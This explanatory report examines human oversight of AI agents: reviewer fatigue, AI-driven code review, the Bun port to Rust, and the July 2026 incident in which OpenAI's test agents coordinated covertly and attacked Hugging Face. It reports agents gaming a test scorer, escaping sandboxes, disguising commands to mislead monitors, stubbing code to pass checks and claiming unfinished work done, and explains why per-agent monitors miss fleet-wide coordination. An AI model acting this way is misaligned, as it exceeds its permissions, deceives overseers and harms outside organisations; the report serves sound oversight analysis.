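| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The last column follows almost directly from the formula. With C = 25 and all 125 actions escalated, the reviewer's reliability is perfect for the first 25 reviews, declines over the next 40 and is 0.2 for the last 60. If dangerous actions were spread evenly, about 52 percent would get through. Turan's figure is higher, at 57 percent, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the sequence. Escalating 64 percent of actions cuts the number of reviews to 80, which removes 45 of the least reliable ones.

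The result depends on untested assumptions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The 125 actions are a small set chosen to be difficult, and Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. An AI model playing three reviewer personas labelled the same actions, and the personas agreed only moderately. The most pragmatic labelled 87 safe and the most cautious 45. Their disagreement is at best a hint of how human reviewers would differ.

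In the model, reviewing every action is harmful only when it overloads individual reviewers. Five reviewers with C = 25 could take 25 actions each and would catch every dangerous one. The practical lesson is to limit reviews per person, much like the refinery's limit on alarms. Deliberately overloading reviewers is also a known security risk.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that the model overestimates how reliable a fresh reviewer is. The testers caught 17 percent early in a session, compared with 100 percent in the model. If reliability starts that low, choosing the best escalation rate changes little, and a team would gain more from a better guard or a more informative prompt.

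### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think the harm goes beyond temporary fatigue. They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users want the work finished but must also oversee the agent doing it. The agent produces more than they can follow, so they fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting a plan because it reads well.

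Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not report a case of it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on user signals, including approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for sounding confident, which would make the next round of approvals even less careful.

The proposals fall into six groups. Developers would build some into the software, and the organisations that use agents would have to adopt the rest.

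| Group | An example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choice of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, then presents related actions together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The team plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Staff regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
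| Roles | Reviewers do not benefit from approving, and have no output targets |

It is a position paper and tests none of these measures. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike software that slows them down.

One objection they discuss is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person must follow its plan while it is under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but argue that a tired or unskilled reviewer cannot use them well. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues partly supports both sides, since the best prompt more than halved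 the number of unsafe approvals but still left many.

The more direct opposing view is that people should see fewer requests and that software should choose them. Anthropic argues that legally requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve attention for decisions that need it, but they want those decisions to take more effort.

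An example shows how much it matters which actions a person reviews. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If a person sees every action and catches 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, they stop between one and two. If a classifier with Anthropic's measured error rates picks the cases instead, the person sees about 48, of which eight are dangerous, and has time to spend several minutes on each. But the classifier misses one or two dangerous actions, which run without anyone seeing them.

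On these numbers, filtering is clearly better than approving each action, and the friction that Mitchell and colleagues recommend becomes practical when people review 48 requests instead of 10,000. It is less certain that people would use the extra time well. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 56 percent of developers accepted malicious code even though a monitor had warned them. None of these experiments followed people who spent weeks handling only a classifier's exceptions.

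Planting errors would settle the question for a particular team. Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one error per person, and it exposed a weakness that a 97 percent approval rate could not. Bainbridge's objection to staged failures is easier to meet here, because the software can reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has answered. The test changes only the text of the prompt, so a wrong answer does no damage.

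## Software review when agents write more than people can read

At most software companies, a colleague must approve a developer's work before it joins the shared code. The developer groups related edits into a proposed change, called a pull request, and the colleague comments on it, asks for corrections or accepts it. This review judges the finished work, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the agent before a command runs. But the reviewer still has to read the code, and agents have made writing code much faster than reading it. At one company that doubled its output per developer, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.

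### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 changes proposed by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

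Average output roughly doubled, from 21.2 changes per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output jumped by about 12 percent when they started using AI tools, then kept rising with use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so nobody can say exactly how much of the doubling AI caused. The main estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

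The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of changes more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had twice as many changes to review and, because the changes were larger, roughly 2.4 times as many lines.

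### How review changed

The company used AI reviewers to close most of the gap. They examined about 19 percent of changes before the target and 84 percent by the end. The table applies the published shares to a company that starts with 100 changes a month and grows at the same rate.

| What each change received from people | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
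| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, but reviewers who read twice as many changes with the same care would probably have commented on more of them.

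Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of correction.

The slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025. This figure fell in 2026, but He and colleagues show that reviewers had not caught up. For changes that a person commented on, the same measure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall delay fell because more changes were merged without a person commenting on them, so a manager who tracked only the overall figure would have thought the problem was over.

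### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes during the study. The share of proposed changes that were merged also fell, from 91 to 85 percent. The researchers call these figures stable and take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, but quality could still have declined in several ways.

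Someone has to notice a defect before anyone can revert the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. Some defects take a long time to appear, such as an unexploited security hole or a design that makes later work harder. AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so many had been in use for less than six months when the data ended.

Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and agents make repairs easy. Bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The data don't show whether those bugs were old or new. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin. This suggests that the extra fixes came more from developers being busier than from faults in the AI-written changes.

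Finally, even if the share of changes that need reverting stays constant, users experience more failures as the number of changes grows. If one change in a hundred needs reverting, a company with 100 changes a month has one failure and a company with 310 has about three. A company that wants to know whether its review still works would learn more from counting defects that reach users, or from planting errors and seeing who catches them.

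### What a fixed review stage does to the gain

Suppose a team writes 50 changes a week and its reviewers have 30 hours a week to read them. At half an hour each, they can review 60. If agents triple the output to 150, the team can release only 60 properly reviewed changes a week, 20 percent more than before, and the other 90 join the queue. After four weeks, 360 changes are waiting, which would take the reviewers six weeks to read. Adding more agents would only lengthen the queue. To keep it from growing, the team has to review each change in 12 minutes, let most of them through unread, or run fewer agents.

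In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find a similar loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, saved 180 percent more sets of edits than they would have otherwise, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

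The economists explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the work that arrives from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra work from AI is a poor replacement for missing human effort. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula is:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

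X is the arriving work and H is the human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If human effort stays fixed, doubling X raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited X raises it by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues infer from the pattern of gains that people are the bottleneck, so the evidence is indirect. A release can contain any number of changes, so a project that publishes once a month may deliver much more software without publishing more often. Customer demand may be another limit. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the economists studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

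According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help. For many software teams, that means automating part of the review.

### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. Many such mistakes are rejected by the compiler for another language, Rust, when it translates code into a form that a computer can run. In May 2026, Sumner had copies of Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust, which he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so this account comes from the company that sells Claude.

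Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to many agents. The work went through these stages:

1. **Rules:** he spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also drew up a table of how long each piece of memory should last.
2. **Trial:** agents translated three files, so that he could test the process before using it on all 1,448.
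3. **Translation:** one agent wrote each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
4. **Compiling:** the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' list of jobs.
5. **Testing:** agents worked through the failing tests until every test passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

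Tests did most of the checking of the program's behavior. The Linux tests alone numbered more than 60,000 and contained nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

### What the engineer looked at

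The port added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute without sleeping. Instead, he spent most of the time watching the workflows' output for recurring mistakes. When he found one, he changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

Early on, for example, several agents sharing a copy of the code disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded unfinished edits, so he banned those commands. Later, agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which left code that compiled but did nothing. Agents had also begun writing long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within hours.

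This is exception-based supervision of the process. One new instruction can prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files, much as marking a blacked-out region spares Waymo's assistants from giving the same answer thousands of times. But someone has to notice the pattern, because the compiler would have accepted the empty functions.

Before merging, Sumner checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the old and new code. He also read "a lot of the code" himself with the two versions side by side, though he doesn't say how much.

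Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, and says the team has fixed them all. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line inside a check ran in every Zig build, but Rust removes such checks, along with the code inside them, from the version that users receive. The feature worked in the developers' test builds but failed for some users.

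Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The compiler, the tests and two reviewing agents all failed to catch it. A comment beside the value described it as a stand-in, so a person who read that line would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

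Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, but the total includes only those that someone has found. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, which Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed by finding the names of Rust files in his own copy. This wide use gives hidden faults more chances to surface.

### Why a port suits this kind of supervision

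A port has an unusually clear definition of success, because the new program should do what the old one did. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. Because the tests existed before the agents started, the agents' misunderstandings could not have shaped them.

Most software work lacks these advantages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, much of the extra output was new features and bug fixes. A new feature has no old version to compare it with, and someone has to decide what it should do. If an agent writes both the feature and its tests, it may build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass.

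A team also can't rely on an agent's claim to have finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44 percent of them, according to an outside check. People can still spend less time reading code for new features if they write or closely review the tests first, since tests are usually easier to judge than the code. Even good tests give little evidence of whether the code is secure or easy to change. After the merge, Bun's team therefore added 11 rounds of automated security review and a program that feeds Bun unusual input around the clock, and people review the resulting fixes.

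### Reading everything, the riskiest changes or a sample

When tests are not enough, a team has to decide what people should read. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, 20 of them defective. The reviewers have 50 hours, enough to read 100 changes for half an hour each, and a careful reader catches three-quarters of the defects in the changes they read. Software ranks the changes by risk and places 12 of the 20 defective ones among the top 100. Jarmak uses the mix of 20 defective changes in 1,000 as an illustration, and the other figures are assumptions.

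| What people read | Time per change | Defective changes they see | Defects they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 minutes | 20 | Depends on how well they read in a hurry |
| The 100 riskiest | 30 minutes | 12 | 9 |
| A random 100 | 30 minutes | 2 | 1 or 2 |

Reading everything works better than using the risk ranking only if people catch more than 45 percent of defects in three minutes. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, although checking a short command is a different task from checking a page of code. For a small team whose changes are few and short, full review is still the safest choice.

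How well the ranking works depends on how risk is defined. A sensible ranking would put changes to logins, payments and stored data near the top, along with anything hard to undo. But even that ranking would probably have put Bun's faulty check near the bottom, because the line looked like a faithful translation.

The 50 hours are best spent mostly on the riskiest changes, with a few hours on a random sample of the rest, because the sample can reveal kinds of defect that the ranking misses. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

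### Agents per person, by the companies' own account

Sumner reports one engineer for about 64 agents at the peak of the port. This is his own figure, and it covers one project that had most of his attention for 11 days. It also counts the agents that checked the work. While the agents were fixing compiler errors, 16 of them corrected code, 32 reviewed the corrections (two reviewers for each correcting agent) and 16 applied the reviewers' suggestions.

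Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed said they ran only two to four agents each, on separate tasks. Sumner's agents shared one goal and got most of their corrections from the compiler, the tests and one another. A company that used his ratio for new features would need another source of corrections, or its engineers would have to supply them.

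## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI did not detect the attack as it happened. OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

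Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the company's detection and response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would study and could remove confidential material from their text. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who at OpenAI saw what, and when, comes from the company itself.

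### How separate agents began to work together

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum ability. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. About 95 percent of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

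Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40 percent, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

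The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of the assignments they received from it. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. Some agents recruited others, whose budgets were almost used up, to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. An agent working alone could not have run such an experiment, because it would have failed its task before it could use the result.

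The agents' main aim was to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed at once by submitting it. Wijk and colleagues say the agents instead went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, while OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to the tasks. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task.

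### What OpenAI's staff saw

The agents left records from the beginning, and people at OpenAI looked at some of them well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the records or alerts contained | Who looked | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | The first notes between agents | OpenAI mentions nobody | They kept running |
| About 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI mentions no stop |
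| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | Staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service | Incident responders, who found that agents had taken control of the service | OpenAI paused some tests, rebuilt the service and restarted on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | A new message board, internet access and the attack | OpenAI mentions nobody | They kept running |
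| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI staff, who asked whether the company's own data were affected | They kept running |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | Staff began stopping ExploitGym after five and a half hours |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Incident responders, with Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely |

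The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. The monitor worked, and the right people investigated and correctly identified which test the scanning came from, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the company took the activity to be part of the evaluation. This is an easy mistake to make in a hacking test, because an attack on the wrong target looks much like the assigned work. Tracing the scanning to a test did not establish that the test allowed it.

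On 5 July the responders found much clearer evidence, but OpenAI treated it as a software problem. It closed the weakness, told the software's supplier and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The fix had closed one route but had not changed what the agents would do when they got stuck. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. The on-call staff had found it more than a week earlier, but the information had not reached the people who needed it.

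OpenAI's oversight did not end the attack either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, though they suspect that some external process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. It came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A team that takes hours to act on an alert may therefore also lose the use of its monitoring tool.

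OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the attack.

OpenAI took even longer to stop everything. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, but six days later it found and shut down another version. It had no tool for stopping every agent of one kind across the company, and it is now building one.

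Eight and a half days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face and the first attempt to stop the test. The delay was much longer in a case involving Medicare, a government health insurance scheme. An agent gained access on 18 June, but OpenAI did not discover this until August, at least six weeks later, and it notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Hugging Face had already published an account of the intrusion into its systems, which helped OpenAI connect that intrusion to its agents within about a day of its own alert. A less noticeable intrusion may be discovered only when someone searches old records. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but in the Medicare case it notified the government at least ten days after the discovery.

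### What a monitor misses when it watches one agent at a time

A monitor that reads each agent's record separately can miss work that several agents share. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found exposed credentials and posted them for others to use. When an agent found a weakness, others reproduced the method and built on it. One agent's record might contain only a small step, with the reason for it in another agent's message.

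Limits on each agent's activity have the same weakness. According to California's lawsuit, about 700 agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over several days. That averages about 25 per agent, though the most active agents presumably took far more. An alarm set at 100 actions per agent would have missed many of the agents, but one set at 100 actions for the whole fleet would have gone off almost immediately.

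Messages between agents can also mislead a monitor about what an agent has permission to do. Claude Code's classifier, for example, judges an action partly by comparing it with the user's instructions, but in the attack many assignments came from other agents. When Wijk and colleagues used AI to review the records, one AI reviewer suggested that a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was less worrying because the other agents had approved it. A monitor has to identify which messages carry a person's authority, and it should not treat agreement among agents as permission.

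The records themselves may be wrong. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made one command look like another. These cases were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful attempts would be harder to spot. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the investigators found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them, so OpenAI may be referring to different logs. A safer design would take its records from a system that the agents cannot reach.

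Even so, a monitor that read a single transcript, rather than the whole fleet's, would often have had enough to raise an alarm, because agents wrote openly in their reasoning about the message board and about cheating. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how busy the message board was by then, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they already had an alert two weeks before the attack.

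### What it takes to watch the whole fleet

To reconstruct the attack, Wijk and colleagues had to combine about 1,300 transcripts with a copy of the main message board and trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. They also found that agents had used other channels, including files on outside services.

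To detect such a group while it is forming, a team needs the same information in real time. Logs should record when each action happened and which agent took it, and shared services should log which agents read a file as well as which write to it. Software could then look for patterns across the fleet, such as many agents using the same credential or contacting the same outside site. It could also show which agents are passing work to which others, so that the team can stop the whole group instead of only the agent that triggered the alarm.

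OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so any message between them warranted an alert, whatever it contained. A simple alarm for such messages could have gone off on the first evening. Monitoring is harder in a fleet whose agents are allowed to cooperate, because the monitor must distinguish useful coordination from the forbidden kind. The operators of such a fleet could route all permitted messages through one official channel and set an alarm for any other contact.

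People cannot read this many transcripts unaided. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading five tokens a second, the rate Long and colleagues cite, would need about 35 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. For comparison, Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents at a time, 25 times as many as used the message board.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A second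 model from another company might catch some of these mistakes if it did not share the first model's biases.

### Wider monitoring and two pauses

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July, OpenAI shut down the computing service that its agents used in training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued under restrictions.

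OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and wants to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

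An hour would have been fast enough in July, because the agents took nearly 13 hours after running their first commands on a Hugging Face machine to gain administrator control over several groups of machines. But the rule depends on what staff count as a false alarm. On 27 June, staff had an explanation for the alert, and they might have dismissed it under the new rule too. OpenAI is therefore also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would make the June mistake less likely, but if a monitor raises many false alarms, the pauses could become too frequent for staff to accept.

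On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, but California says five, apparently counting from the public announcement on 25 September.

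During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and again found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

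On 22 October, the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for earlier incidents. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case found so far. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its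 agents at least 80 times and had disclosed only 27 of those cases. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri, quoted in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, objects that the state has singled out one company for industry-wide risks.

OpenAI is now giving METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to its internal models and monitoring systems. This is more access than the August investigators had, but Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may still withhold material.

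### Whether a faulty test says anything about ordinary fleets

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario", which it attributes to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Its data support the importance of the impossible tasks, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it added the instructions and surrounding software of its customer products. Hacking is also unusually hard to notice during a hacking test. An alert that an invoice-processing agent had begun scanning a network would be much harder to dismiss.

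However, the behaviour had started during more ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent tried to break through restrictions when it could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file about proteins posted the first message on the earlier board. Missing files and withheld permissions are common in any company. METR has also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

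A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but a large fleet could still contain several agents that would attack infrastructure. Suppose one agent in 40 would do so under the test's conditions. In a fleet of 30,000, that is 750 agents, and a hundredfold reduction leaves seven or eight. Those few would be less likely to find one another and form a group, but even one could do serious harm. The message board that 1,200 agents used began with a single request for help.

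The number of agents that misbehaved in July is therefore a poor guide to how many would misbehave in an ordinary fleet. The oversight failures are more likely to recur elsewhere. Staff found an innocent explanation for an alert, repaired a service without asking why agents had attacked it, and lacked a quick way to stop every agent of the same kind. None of these failures depended on agents being given an impossible task, and a company whose agents process invoices could repeat them all.

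## What the cases require in staff, reliability and ways to intervene

The number of people a fleet needs depends mainly on how often its monitor raises false alarms. The harm they fail to prevent depends on how often the agents do something dangerous, how much of it the monitor flags and how well people respond. Companies rarely publish these figures. Some publish a ratio of people to agents, but it is a poor substitute because oversight has failed both with one person for four agents and with one for more than 40.

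| Case | People to agents | What raises the exception | Time before harm | Safe fallback | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drones | 1 to 4 | Mostly the operator, who has to notice it | Minutes, or 30 seconds to veto a weapon | Circling | Operators overlooked problems |
| DARPA's swarms | 1 commander to about 100, but 1 to 13 with all of one team's staff | The robots and the support staff | 10 to 20 minutes of battery | Flying home | Commanders lost track of their robots when the network failed |
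| Delivery drones under the proposed US rule | No fixed ratio | The aircraft | Seconds before a collision, minutes before the battery runs out | Landing at a preselected site | Nothing yet, but many drones could not detect aircraft that send no signal |
| Waymo on an ordinary day | About 70 to 3,000 | The car | Seconds | Stopping or pulling over | An assistant misjudged a school bus's signals |
| Waymo in the blackout | The same 70 | Many cars at once | Minutes | Stopping, which blocked streets | Requests came faster than answers |
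| Refineries | 1 to a console | Preset thresholds | Minutes to hours | Shutting down | Floods of alarms hid the important ones |
| Coding agents | 1 to between 2 and 4 | A permission prompt or a classifier | Almost none once a command runs | Waiting for an answer | Testers approved six in seven dangerous commands |
| The port of Bun | 1 to 64 at the peak | The compiler, the tests and reviewing agents | Days or weeks, until release | Leaving the code unmerged | At least 19 faults got past every check |
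| OpenAI's test agents | Not published | Monitors, then the victim | About 13 hours from first commands to wide control | Pausing, but with no tool to stop every copy | Staff explained away an alert two weeks before the attack |

In five of these cases (both of Waymo's, the refineries, the coding agents and OpenAI), something flagged the danger, and the failure came afterwards. A team therefore can't calculate its risk from the quality of its monitor alone.

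### Staffing a fleet of 1,000 agents

No company has published enough to work out its staffing in full, so every input in this example is an assumption.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 |
| Actions per agent per day | 500 |
| Harmful actions | 1 in 100,000 |
| Monitor's recall | 90% |
| Flagged harmful actions that people judge correctly and stop in time | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 0.5% |
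| Time to review an alert | 2 minutes |
| Review time per person per day | 6 hours |

The agents take 500,000 actions a day, five of which are harmful. On average, the monitor flags 4.5 of the five, and people stop 4.05 of those flagged. About 0.95 harmful actions a day get through, including 0.5 that the monitor misses and 0.45 that it flags but people miss.

The monitor flags about 2,500 harmless actions a day. Reviewing all the alerts takes 83 hours, or 14 people working six hours each. With three eight-hour shifts, four or five reviewers are on duty at a time, or one for about 214 agents. To cover seven days a week, the company would employ about 20 reviewers, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

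Two formulas give these results:

harmful actions let through per day = N × a × p × (1 − R × q)

hours of review per day ≈ N × a × f × t

N is the number of agents, a is the number of actions each takes per day, p is the share of actions that are harmful, R is the recall, and q is the share of flagged harmful actions that people stop. In the second formula, which leaves out the few alerts that are real, f is the false alarm rate and t is the review time in hours.

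Making the agents safer does little to reduce the number of staff needed, because the harmful share appears only in the first formula. The false alarm rate appears only in the second, so lowering it does not by itself make the fleet safer.

At 0.95 a day, between 28 and 29 harmful actions get through in a month. For only one a month to get through with the same monitor and people, the agents would have to take a harmful action once in 2.85 million actions instead of once in 100,000. The company would still need 14 people a day.

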